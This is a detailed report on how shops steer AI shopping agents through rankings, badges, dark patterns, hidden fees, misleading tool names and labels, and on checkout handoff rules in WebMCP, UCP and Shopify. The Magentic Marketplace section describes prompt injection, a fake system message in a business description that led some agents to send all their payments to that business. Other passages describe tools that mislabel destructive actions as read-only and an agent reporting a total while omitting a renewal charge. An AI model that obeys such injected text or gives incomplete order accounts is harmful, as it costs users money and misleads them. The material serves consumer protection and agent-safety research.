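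Cuvin and colleagues also suggest that longer reasoning gives a trick more chances to work. In one task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer on a site where a pop-up had a message telling shoppers to secure one model before it disappeared. With a small allowance for reasoning, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought another model. With a large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the message might be a sign of a worthwhile product and bought the advertised model. Across the tasks, the dark patterns' success rate rose from about 38% to 71% when the allowance was increased from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Extra reasoning made little difference to o3.

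### Rankings, labels and ratings

A shop can steer buyers by choosing which products come first and which get a badge, without any trick that a regulator would call a dark pattern. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in two rows of four and asked them to pick a good one for a typical person. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to estimate the effect of each separately. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

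A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the models chose it. With everything else equal, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and five times as often in the middle of the top row. For both Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row helped its seller about as much as halving the price. All three models favored the top row, but they favored different columns. Telling them to ignore position did not remove the effect.

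For a product with a 10% chance of being selected, a "Sponsored" label reduced that chance to 8–9%, while the shop's own "Overall Pick" badge raised it to 20–43%. Increasing the average rating by a tenth of a star raised it to 15–20%. The small penalty for "Sponsored" offers little protection, because sellers who pay for the label usually get a better position too.

It can be sensible for agents to respond to ratings and badges, since these can carry real information, and people respond to rankings too. Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, so we can't tell whether agents do worse than people. But when the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time.

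### Models released in 2026

Most of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, in nine simulated marketplaces. Each request had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met the stated requirements. *CAVEAT* ran every task in a neutral shop and again in a shop that used eight kinds of steering, including sponsored placement, late fees and scarcity messages. All prices and product facts were true in both versions.

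Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the steering shops. The strongest agent in this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91% to 54%. The steering shops used all eight techniques together, which makes this a stress test, but some techniques lowered scores considerably on their own. In the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 100% to 63% with only sponsored placement, to 75% with only biased ranking, and to 83% with only late fees.

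Greater capability helped here, contrary to *DECEPTICON*'s findings. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the steering version of the general store rose from 52% to 90% with more reasoning. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) also found larger models more faithful to their users. The measures differ, so an agent that gets lost scores badly in *CAVEAT* but can look resistant in *DECEPTICON*. The models have also changed. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored zero in the steering store, so size helped only in the newer generation.

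The improvement disappeared in a bigger shop. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning, a catalogue of 2,112 products across 88 pages of results. It found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steering runs, where it always stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable. More capable models have come out since, but there do not seem to be any published tests of them on pages like these.

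### Warning the agent, or making it check

Written warnings help a little. Cuvin and colleagues described common dark patterns to four agents and told the agents to avoid them, which lowered the patterns' success rate by an average of 12 percentage points. Telling the agent which kind of dark pattern was on the page lowered the rate by 29 points, but this test assumed a perfect detector. When used as detectors, the same models spotted the dark pattern in only 63–73% of tasks. Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly how to avoid a particular trick, and the agents still fell for it 43% of the time.

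Agents can miss simple arithmetic errors even when told to check for them. In one test, Shi and colleagues set the checkout total 20% too high. They told agents to check that the total matched the items, shipping and taxes, and to stop if it did not. GPT-5.1 consistently missed the discrepancy.

*CAVEAT* found that a fixed procedure worked better than written advice. Before browsing, the agent had to write down the user's requirements and stated priorities. It also had a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched widely enough and whether any missing fact could change the choice. In the large catalogue, the procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from zero to 80%, while written advice to do the same things raised it to only 13%. The procedure took 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing in the general store, and it did almost nothing for a smaller open model, which reached 4%.

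### What disappears with the page

Agents often fail on visual pages, and structured interfaces can partly protect their users from manipulation that depends on layout and emphasis. When Cuvin and colleagues gave one model, GLM-4.5V, each page's accessibility tree instead of a labelled screenshot, the dark patterns' success rate fell from 65% to 45%. The model also failed outright more often, which may explain some of the drop. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent picked the first option in 56% of nearly 15,000 trials, but almost every time when it worked from images.

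*SusBench* gives a rough idea of what else would disappear. The last column of this table gives the nearest equivalent a seller could build into a structured interface.

| Dark pattern | People's avoidance rate | Agents' avoidance rates | Equivalent without a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingly prominent button | 100% | 95–100% | None |
| Button that shames people for refusing | 85% | 83–97% | None |
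| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% | None |
| Fake popularity claim | 91% | 93–94% | The same claim in the product data |
| Forced extra step | 92% | 83–92% | An unnecessary required input |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 45–84% | A paid result with no label |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 34–52% | A confusing description of an input |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% | A default value |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% | A fee missing from the reply |

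Most agents already handled the three patterns with no equivalent in a structured interface well, though screenshot-only agents had trouble with pop-ups. The three patterns that agents handled worst depend on wording, defaults and missing facts, all of which a seller can move into a structured interface. The figures for hidden information need some caution, because Guo and colleagues counted a failure whenever the agent or person did not open the link to the extra fee, whether or not it would have changed their decision.

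Rankings and badges also sway agents that see no page. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain list of product data, like one a shop's server might return. Claude Sonnet 4 was about seven times as likely to choose a product listed first as the same product listed last. The "Overall Pick" badge had a stronger effect than it did on the page, raising a 10% chance of selection to 56–73%, perhaps because the agents had no pictures to consider. Telling the agents that the user was price-sensitive greatly weakened the badge's effect, so users can recover some control by stating what matters to them. Sales language inside tools also sways agents, though *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that structured fields weaken its effect.

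For the coffee order, a structured interface would remove a pop-up offering a free mug, but the $4 extra could remain as a default in the tool that fills the cart. The $28 rival with free shipping might not appear in the results. An agent or a watching user could scroll down a page to look for it, but an agent calling a tool can only choose from what the tool returns.

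## What a seller can still hide in a structured interface

Suppose the agent orders the coffee through the shop's tools instead of its pages. It sends the cart tool a product code and a quantity, and the shop's server sends back this invented reply:

```json
{
  "item": "House blend, one bag",
  "price": 24.00,
  "shipping": 6.95,
  "extras": [{ "code": "FRESH", "price": 4.00 }],
  "total_due_today": 34.95,
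  "plan": {
    "id": "intro_monthly",
    "terms": { "renews": true, "next_price": 32.00 }
  }
}
```

The agent correctly reports that the coffee is in the cart and that the total is $34.95 with shipping, but it doesn't tell the user that the order includes a $4 extra or that it renews every month at a higher price. The shop sent the agent both facts. The renewal price is in "terms", nested inside "plan", and an agent told to buy a bag of coffee can easily treat it as a detail. A careful buyer could have found it on the shop's page, but in a chat app the user may see it only if the agent passes it on.

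A shop can have a good reason to keep its replies to agents short. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a WebMCP tool's description and 1,500 for its output. To save space, a shop could return only the plan's code, "intro_monthly", and give the renewal price in reply to a separate call, which the agent may never make.

### Dark patterns without a page

Colin Gray, Nataliia Bielova, Cristiana Santos and Thomas Mildner sorted dark patterns into five families in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns*. *Playful but Persuasive* (2025), a study of children's apps, lists the families with short definitions. Some families depend on the screen much more than others.

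Interface interference means using the screen to favour one choice, confuse people or hide a better option. Much of it is impossible without a page, because a tool has no bright "Accept" button next to a pale grey "Decline". But a seller can still set bad defaults. For example, the cart tool's schema can include an optional input for the $4 extra that defaults to "true". An agent that reads the schema carefully will send "false", but it is normal to leave out optional inputs, and doing so here adds the extra. The shop's server can also add the extra even if the schema doesn't list it, in which case the agent finds out only from the reply.

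Sneaking, which includes revealing fees late, also works without a page. The seller can put a fee in a field that only a later call returns. The coffee shop's search tool can return $24, its cart tool can add the shipping, and its checkout tool can add a service charge. Each reply is accurate, but an agent that compares roasters by their search results will rank the $24 bag ahead of the $28 bag with free shipping. To compare them properly, it would have to fill a cart at both shops.

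Agents don't always make that effort. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where inspecting a product's details had an artificial cost. With this cost and only a vague instruction, the agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price, according to *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). Real calls also take time and use tokens, so a shop that spreads its charges over several calls may benefit even without intending to. A user can help by stating the goal precisely, for example "the lowest cost over a year, including shipping".

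Obstruction means making something harder than it needs to be. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) classifies "immortal accounts" and designs that prevent price comparison as obstruction. The simplest version in a structured interface is a missing tool. The coffee shop can offer a tool to start a subscription and none to cancel it. An agent in a browser can look for a cancellation page, but an agent that only calls the shop's server may have to tell the user to phone. Before subscribing, an agent can easily check for this gap by searching the list of tools for one that cancels, whereas a person would have to hunt through the account pages.

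Forced action makes people do something unrelated or unwanted before they can continue, such as registering for an account. A tool can do the same with a required input. If the cart tool won't run without a phone number, an agent that knows the user's number can supply it, whereas a person might have resented the question and left.

Social engineering exploits biases and social norms. *SusBench* found that shaming a buyer for refusing an offer had little effect on agents using visual pages. Claims about popularity or scarcity fit easily into a product description, but their effects on agents are hard to predict. Harvard Business Review (2026) published tests of eight common promotional tactics on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people, while scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects.

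Sellers can look for wording that makes a particular model more likely to choose their product. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which rewriting a mousepad's description raised its share of a GPT-4.1 agent's purchases by more than 20 percentage points. Most rewrites in the experiment had little or no effect, but a seller can try hundreds and keep the best. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that agents' choices shift "predictably and substantially", although agents don't have the cognitive limits that explain many human biases.

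Persuasion can also come from the platform, which may earn money from sponsored results. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) reports a test by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models helped users book flights. Fifteen favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. A seller that pays for sponsored placement doesn't need to hide anything in its own tools.

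### Unclear names and unnecessary questions

Two further problems can arise even if the seller isn't deceptive. Victor Huang of Microsoft described both in his November 2025 slides, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*.

A shopping site might offer a tool named "finalizeCart". The name could mean "show the finished cart for review" or "complete the purchase". If the agent picks the wrong meaning, a user who only wants to see the final cart could end up with an order. On a page, a person would probably notice a card number field or a total above the button. An agent choosing from a list of tools has only the name, the description and the inputs, and "finalizeCart" may need no inputs.

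Huang asked who would be to blame. The agent's developer could say that the site should have chosen a clear name and tested it with different agents and in different languages. The site's owner could answer that the agent misread a reasonable name. Huang notes in the slides that this isn't really a security problem, since nobody attacked anyone, but an accidental order costs the buyer as much as one caused by an attack. Developers could easily leave much less room for error by using names such as "review_cart" and "place_order".

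Huang's second example, about privacy, is a tool for finding dresses. A harmless version takes a size and a price. Another version also takes the customer's age, her location and whether she is pregnant. On a web form, most people would find the pregnancy question odd and leave it blank or close the page. An agent may already know the answer from earlier conversations and fill it in because the schema includes a field for it.

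Agents are useful partly because they can fill in a user's personal details without asking. Huang's dress example comes from WebMCP's own documentation, which describes an agent that already knows the user's dress size and may convert it to European units. The same ability lets a site collect the age, size and location of a visitor who never signed in, and build a profile from them. Huang described this as a possibility and did not report a live shop doing it.

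WebMCP's security and privacy questionnaire acknowledges that malicious tools can request more personal data than they need, and argues that WebMCP doesn't make this worse than other kinds of tools do. That seems right, but for someone who used to do their own shopping, the more relevant comparison is with a form on a web page, which showed them the questions before they answered.

Browsers could show users the tools a site registers for agents, but the draft WebMCP design doesn't require that. A browser asks the user before it gives a site access to the camera or microphone. But the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group complains that a site can register any number of WebMCP tools as soon as someone visits, with no visible sign and no request for permission.

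Chrome for Developers also advises agent developers to use personal data only when a tool strictly needs it. It suggests adding a second model, called a critic, to compare each planned call with the user's request before the agent sends it. A critic has a fair chance of flagging the dress tool's pregnancy input, because most dress searches plainly don't need it. Location is harder to judge, since a shop may need it to work out delivery. The critic can't rely on the schema's list of required inputs to decide, because the shop wrote that list.

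### What descriptions and labels can guarantee

An agent can't know what a tool will do just because the tool has a clear name and asks for little input. The site supplies both the description the agent reads before the call and the reply it reads afterwards. Much of the tool's code runs on a server that the agent can't inspect. The agent also can't test the tool by calling it if the call itself places the order.

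*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool described as looking up a user's profile. Its code instead deletes the profile and returns the message "ok", so neither the description nor the reply would reveal the deletion.

Researchers also measured how often descriptions and code disagree in 10,240 MCP servers. Their software traced which functions call which, used a language model to summarise what the code does, and compared the summaries with each project's documentation. In about 13% of the servers, the documentation covered less than 80% of what the code did. The e-commerce category had only 72 servers, and 11 of them fell below 80%. One financial server offered access to a broker's services, but its documentation didn't mention that it could submit and cancel trades.

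The 13% figure doesn't show how many servers deceive anyone, since a developer may leave out a minor function or forget to update a file. The comparison also relied on a language model's reading of the code. The study needed the servers' source code, which a shop would rarely publish, so for most purchases neither the agent nor an outside researcher could repeat the check.

Sites can label their tools, and agents use the labels to decide when to be careful. MCP has had four such labels since March 2025. The best known, readOnlyHint, marks a tool that only reads information. The others indicate whether a change destroys something, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. WebMCP also has readOnlyHint and a newer label, consequentialHint, for actions such as booking travel or transferring money.

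A tool's label has no effect on what its code does. A server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project notes in a blog post on tool annotations. Under the specification, agents' developers should therefore not trust labels unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a label knowing it might be false. The project responded by calling all the labels hints and letting each developer decide how much weight to give them.

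Under MCP's defaults, an agent should assume that a tool without labels changes things, may do so destructively, and isn't safe to repeat. But many servers have no labels, and developers differ in how strictly they follow these defaults. A false label is a more serious problem than a missing one because it can remove a safeguard that the defaults would have kept. According to InfoQ, readOnlyHint helps an agent decide when it can skip asking the user for confirmation. A coffee shop that labelled its subscription tool read-only could get an order through without the user confirming it.

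An accurate label can also lead an agent to disclose private data. Huang's dress search changes nothing on the site, so readOnlyHint would be accurate. An agent relying on that label could skip the confirmation and send the shop the customer's age and pregnancy status. The label only describes changes to the site's data, not what information the site receives.

Shops may also disagree about which actions need a warning. The MACH Alliance, an association of business software companies, observes that neither WebMCP nor the commerce protocols define which shopping actions are risky. One shop might mark the start of a free trial as consequential, while another marks only the final payment. An agent that buys from both relies on each shop's own judgement, which nobody has audited.

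The Model Context Protocol project recommends real restrictions, such as limits on the agent's permissions, when someone needs a guarantee. An agent with no means of payment can't buy anything by calling "finalizeCart", whatever the name means. But a WebMCP tool runs inside the user's signed-in session, and the shop may already have a card on file.

Ordinary web pages can hide the same things that tools can. A button marked "Review order" could also charge a card, and no buyer could read the code behind it. But a person who presses the button usually sees the next page, while an agent that receives a short "ok" may continue and report that nothing went wrong.

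### Trading by structured message

Most experiments with agents and sellers use a shop that displays its products passively. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market with agents on both sides. Assistant agents order meals or hire contractors for customers, and service agents answer for the businesses. There are no pages, but the agents can search, send text, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages.

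Each customer wants certain items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order missing any of these counts as worthless. The researchers set the value of a correct order at twice the average price of its items, then subtracted the price paid. If a meal averages $20, a suitable one bought for $18 leaves the customer $22 better off ($40 minus $18). A $15 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer wanted leaves them $15 worse off.

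Assistants can't see much of the relevant information at first, as with the coffee shop's late charges. Search returns the names and descriptions of businesses, and the assistant has to ask about prices and features. When the researchers gave assistants the three best-matching businesses for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the assistants had to find businesses themselves, the leading commercial models did worse, but still better than buying the cheapest matching menu without checking the features.

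In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. A seller that wants to avoid comparison may therefore gain from a crowded market without hiding anything.

The assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. GPT-4.1 compared offers more than the other models when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

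By contrast, the leading models showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred the first product in a plain list in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, but the task was different. Allouah's agents chose a product directly from the list, while the assistants in the market used the search results to decide whom to contact and were influenced later by the order in which offers arrived.

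The researchers also let businesses manipulate their descriptions. Some businesses claimed fake awards, invented 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection, placing text where an agent will read it as an instruction. One description contained a fake system message ordering agents to choose that restaurant.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation attempts, and GPT-4.1 resisted most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all of their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and popularity claims also worked well on the two open models.

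All the manipulation was in free text, not in the order proposals, which listed items, quantities and prices. This supports giving the important facts their own fields, but an agent still reads the descriptions before it asks for a proposal. The market used invented businesses and fairly simple agents built on models from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to the agents people use now. The agents' tendency to accept early offers is worth testing again, because it appeared even in the models that resisted manipulation best.

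### Different prices or content for agents

An agent that clicks through pages in the user's own browser can look much like the user to a shop. If the agent calls a tool instead, the shop knows the request comes from software. It could then return one price through the tool and show another on the page, or write a different description for each AI model.

A Harvard Business Review article already advises sellers to treat each AI model as a separate market and adapt promotions to the particular agent visiting the site. This can be harmless, since a list of facts suits an agent better than a photograph of a steaming cup. But a user who opens the shop's page to check on the agent may not see the content that influenced the agent's choice.

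The evidence on prices is weaker. PPC Land reported that Productrise, a company that tracks products' visibility on Google, ran the same shopping queries through Google's ordinary search and its AI Mode for 23 days in August 2026, in the United States and the United Kingdom. When the same product appeared in both on the same day, the main price in AI Mode was 21.6% higher on average. This doesn't show that a shop charged AI users more, because Google may have put a different shop's offer first. It also doesn't show what agents are charged, because AI Mode's users were people reading answers on a screen. No one seems to have published a case of a shop charging agents more than people for the same item.

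The worry comes from what sellers already do to people. Lindsay Owens, an economic policy researcher, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in August 2026 about surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge customers different prices. Her testimony, *Your Data, Their Profit*, concerned human shoppers.

Agents could make this kind of pricing harder. *Private Again* (2026), a legal article, argues that an agent hides the person behind it, so a retailer has no zip code, browsing history or stable identity on which to base a discriminatory price. This depends on the agent disclosing little about the customer. An agent that calls Huang's dress tool with the customer's age and location gives the shop a basis for such a price. If the agent uses a WebMCP tool in a signed-in session, the shop can also see the customer's account.

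The clearest difference so far is that many sites show agents nothing. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of them, including 29% of the retail sites. Three of the four large merchants they examined more closely refused the programs at the pages with offers, but let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present.

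Merchants have good reasons to block bots, which can copy catalogues or overload a site, so blocking them doesn't show an intention to mislead. But an agent can't compare the coffee with a rival's if it can't read the rival's site. Blocking also favours agents that don't identify themselves, which makes it harder to tell afterwards which agent saw what.

### Totals that software can check

Structured interfaces also make prices easier for buyers to check than they usually were on web pages. When a shop returns prices as numbers in named fields, an ordinary program can check them every time. It could supply the total that StubHub left off its checkout page and refuse any order over the user's budget.

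For the coffee, the program could add $24, $6.95 and $4 to confirm the $34.95 total. It could also remove the item called "FRESH", which the user never asked for. If it finds the renewal price, it could calculate the $507.40 cost of a year's deliveries. Ordinary code should do these calculations, because a language model can miss a wrong total, as GPT-5.1 did in the test by Shi and colleagues.

An agent's calls are also easier to record than a person's glances at a page. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) describes a debugging interface for WebMCP that can list a page's tools and log every call an agent makes. It is meant for developers, but a consumer group could use something similar to collect the schemas of thousands of shops. The group could then search them in minutes for inputs named "pregnant", or for shops that have a tool to subscribe but none to cancel. Finding the same problems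 on visual pages usually requires checking each page individually.

These checks work only if the fields contain the necessary facts. In the coffee reply, the sum is correct with or without the renewal price, so a program that checks only the arithmetic would approve the order. The program also needs a rule that rejects any recurring charge the user didn't request, and it has to recognise that charge even though one shop may call the field "renews" and another may describe the renewal in a sentence.

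De Valois-Franklin and colleagues distinguish between terms that software can read and terms that are specific enough to settle a question. "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply" can appear in a valid field and still leave an agent unable to determine whether it can return the coffee. They scored 330 online merchants by fixed rules and found that only 18 published enough information to determine the full cost. Some of the missing amounts, such as shipping and tax, depend on the buyer's address, so a cart tool that accepts an address could supply many of them.

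In one of their cases, an agent had to book a resort within a fixed budget and with free cancellation until the day before arrival. The resort gave a nightly rate that included a compulsory charge but didn't mention tax, so the agent could not work out the total. It could still reject the offer because the cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the requirement. Even if the rule had been acceptable, an agent with a strict budget could have stopped because the total was unknown. A seller that leaves out a charge would then lose the sale, whereas StubHub's sales rose when it showed its fees late.

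## Choosing when an agent must show the order to a person

An agent that can't work out the total has to stop and pass the order to a person. The point at which the person takes over the transaction is called a handoff. A handoff can restore some of the checkpoints the agent skipped, provided it comes before payment and the person's screen shows the relevant facts. Current designs differ in what triggers a handoff, who decides to make one and whose screen the person sees.

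### How a checkout moves towards payment

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has detailed rules for when an agent must show the order to a person. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the agent's platform opens a checkout session with a shop and sends it details such as the items and address. Each time, the shop replies with the current order and sets one of six statuses.

| Status | Meaning | What the platform does next |
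|---|---|---|
| incomplete | Something is missing or wrong | Corrects it and sends the checkout again |
| requires_escalation | The shop needs something from the buyer that the platform can't supply | Sends the buyer to the shop's page |
| ready_for_complete | The shop has everything it needs | Places the order |
| complete_in_progress | The shop has accepted the request and is processing it | Waits, without changing the order |
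| completed | The order exists | Shows the confirmation |
| canceled | The session is invalid or has expired | Starts again if the buyer still wants the item |

When a shop reports a problem with an order, its error message includes a severity. "Recoverable" means that software can fix the problem, while two other severities mean that a person is needed. With requires_buyer_input, the order is unfinished because the shop needs information that its structured interface can't accept. With requires_buyer_review, the order is finished, but a rule requires the buyer to authorise it, perhaps because it is expensive or is their first purchase from the shop. The buyer comes specifically to check the order only in the second case, though a buyer supplying a missing detail may happen to notice a wrong item.

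The specification includes an example of an order with three errors. The phone number has the wrong format, the buyer hasn't chosen a delivery window, and the shop has a rule that "Orders over $500 require additional verification". The platform should correct the phone number itself, send the checkout again and read the new reply. If the other two errors remain, it hands the order to the buyer.

In the sample procedure, missing input takes priority over review, so the platform would describe the handoff as "incomplete, additional input from buyer is required" and leave out the $500 rule. The buyer still reaches the shop's page, where the shop can ask for verification, but they might arrive thinking they only have to pick a delivery time.

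Each shop chooses its own rules, and $500 is only an example. A limit on today's total would miss the coffee subscription, because most of its cost comes from later deliveries.

To hand the order to a person, the shop supplies a web address, continue_url, that should open the shop's own checkout with the details already filled in. A session lasts six hours unless the shop sets another limit, so a buyer who doesn't see the request until the next morning may have to start again.

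A buyer should see the order even if the shop flags nothing. By default, an agent may fill the cart and choose the address, but the user must review and place the order on what the specification calls a "trusted and deterministic UI". This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no language model deciding what appears. This default doesn't apply if the shop supports the mandates extension, which lets an agent present a signed record of what the user has authorised.

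Under this default, the ready_for_complete status still allows the platform to finish the purchase "programmatically". The platform's software sends the final request, but without a mandate the user should already have approved the order on the platform's screen.

These rules come from UCP's August 25, 2026 release, still the newest listed in its *Announcements* (2026) in late November. The disclosure and handoff rules were already in the April release. The August release adds "actions", further steps a shop can require, such as proving that the buyer is a student before a discount becomes final.

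### Warnings that have to stay on screen

A warning in UCP is a notice by default. The platform must show a notice, but can put it in a banner and let the buyer dismiss it. A shop can instead mark the warning as a disclosure, which the platform must show beside the item it concerns, along with any image the shop supplies. The platform must not hide or collapse a disclosure, or let the buyer dismiss it. If the platform can't display a disclosure properly, it must send the buyer to the shop's page.

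UCP illustrates this with a set of nut butters. The shop's reply includes an error about a missing email address, which the platform can resolve by itself, and a disclosure that the product contains tree nuts. The platform has to show the allergen warning and its symbol next to the nut butters. A voice assistant without a screen couldn't do that, so it would have to hand over the order.

The coffee shop could use a disclosure for the renewal terms. Its message might look like this invented one:

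```json
{
  "type": "warning",
  "code": "subscription_renewal",
  "path": "$.line_items[0]",
  "content": "Renews monthly at $42.95 until you cancel.",
  "presentation": "disclosure"
}
```

The "path" field ties the warning to the first item in the order, so the platform would have to show the renewal price beside the coffee. That would be better than a web page that mentions renewal only in its linked terms. But the shop decides which disclosures apply, and the platform displays only what it receives.

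If a shop wants the buyer to respond before paying, it has to add an error that forces a handoff, because a disclosure doesn't stop the order or require the buyer to acknowledge the disclosure.

UCP also prohibits changing a quantity without telling anyone. In one example, a platform tries to order 2.75 pounds of steel fasteners from a shop that sells them by the kilogram. The shop can convert the order to 1.25 kg if it returns the new quantity with a warning, or it can reject the change and keep the previous quantity. Since platforms must display warnings, the buyer should learn why the quantity changed. A buyer could have caught the same kind of mistake on an order review page.

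### What happens at Shopify's stores

Most agents that use Shopify's checkout tools can't place an order on their own. According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, most partners that send shoppers to Shopify get `requires_escalation` and a `continue_url` in every reply, and the buyer completes the order on the merchant's storefront.

The buyer therefore gets back the order review and the pay button, but only after the agent has chosen the product. The full total may then appear too late to help the buyer compare products, as with the fees that StubHub showed late.

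At Shopify, a review flag can mean only that the buyer hasn't opted in to buying through that channel, even if nothing about the order itself needs attention.

Developers can also find it hard to predict when a shop will require a person. CartAI, which builds checkout software for agents, describes this problem in *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a post in Shopify's developer forum. Its orders reached `ready_for_complete` with the address, items and totals filled in, but when its software tried to place them, the reply changed to `requires_escalation`, with an instruction to send the buyer to the storefront. CartAI compared several merchants' public profiles and found nothing to show which ones allowed an agent to finish. It asked whether an agent could find out beforehand, and the thread ends without an answer. This is annoying for developers, but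 wrongly expecting the agent to finish is a safe mistake because the buyer ends up looking at the order.

A handoff can also come too early. One of Shopify's sample replies lists two sweaters for a total of $178 and includes a warning that the delivery address is missing. Another sample, with an address, adds $5 for shipping and $14.66 in tax, for a total of $197.66. A platform that asked for approval at the earlier stage would show a price almost $20 too low, even though the shop had hidden nothing.

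The buyer can see the shop's checkout without leaving the agent's app. Shopify's *Embedded Checkout Protocol* describes how a platform can load the checkout inside its app and take over certain parts, such as choosing an address or payment method. The shop's checkout then omits its own version of those parts. The protocol doesn't list the items or the total among the parts a platform can take over, so the shop still displays both.

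The list includes opening links, such as links to policies. If the platform takes this over, a buyer who taps the returns policy depends on the platform to open it. Shopify tells platforms to check such links first because they could be malicious.

### Asking from inside a web page

WebMCP covers many kinds of website actions and has no checkout states. Instead, it has offered a method called requestUserInteraction, which site developers can call in a tool's code. Hora's *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction* gives the example of a tool that deletes an account. When an agent calls the tool, the code pauses and the page shows the user a confirmation prompt warning that deletion is permanent. If the user declines, the tool returns an error and does not delete the account.

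The coffee shop could do the same in its tool for placing orders, showing the $34.95 total and the renewal price before continuing. But the shop writes the question and decides whether to ask it. If it leaves out the method, only the agent or the browser can pause the order. Chrome for Developers advises agents to ask for confirmation "as needed", so each agent's developer decides how often to ask.

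In June 2026, Brandon Walderman, who works on the specification, proposed a replacement called requestUserInput. *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026) describes three modes. In interactive mode, the page asks the question, as under the old method. In form mode, the site sends a list of fields and the agent's app displays the form. In URL mode, the user opens a separate web address, which suits signing in or paying. The form and URL modes are based on elicitation, MCP's existing method for asking users for information.

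The new modes address a problem with browsers that run on a remote server. If someone uses a phone to ask an agent to order coffee, and the agent's browser runs in a data centre, nobody will see a confirmation box on the shop's page. Either the question must be sent to the phone or the page must be opened there.

A W3C Community Group, which develops proposals before they can become standards, discussed this on June 11. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Dominic Farolino had at first favoured form mode but grown sceptical of it. He thought websites would become more complicated if they had to handle local and remote browsing differently, and pointed out that a browser can't always detect when an agent is controlling it. He also noted that a tool can already move the user to another page when it needs something.

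Alex Nahas said that MCP has elicitation so that people can enter passwords without putting them in the agent's context. Walderman replied that a form solves only part of this problem, because the agent's software can still read the answers even if the language model doesn't receive them. He preferred a separate address for sensitive information, and said that URL mode would help someone using a remote browser through a chat app on their phone.

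The group agreed to specify interactive mode first, where someone is already sitting at the browser, and to keep discussing the other two modes. Until it settles those, each company that runs remote browsers for agents needs its own way to reach the user.

The old method's future is also unclear. In the discussion of Walderman's proposal, Farolino supported taking the interface that contains the method out of the draft until the group had a replacement. Chrome for Developers still tells sites, in documentation updated in October, that they can request a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases.

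Other protocols set rules for the app that displays the question. The Agent Client Protocol, which also builds on MCP's elicitation, requires the app to identify the agent asking and provide clear ways to decline or cancel. Users must be able to edit a form's answers before sending them. Before opening a web address, the app must show the host and get the user's consent. Rules like these would help with a remote browser because they apply to the user's own screen.

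### Paying inside ChatGPT, and then outside it

OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, took a different approach with their Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for agents buying from merchants. Stripe's product counsel, Kelsey Velemirovich, described it in a webinar covered by Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*. Stripe wanted merchants to keep control of how their brand and checkout appear, while a Shared Payment Token protected the buyer's payment details.

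ChatGPT used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let shoppers pay without leaving the conversation. Buyers therefore last saw the order in ChatGPT's app before paying. According to thekeyword.co, that arrangement had ended by May 2026.

With ChatGPT and most of Shopify's partners, the agent now helps find the product and the person pays on the seller's page. This again lets the person check the order before paying, but it also gives the seller another chance to use a pre-ticked box or a confusing button. A checkout screen run by the platform could leave those out, though a platform that earns money from sales has its own reasons to make buying easy.

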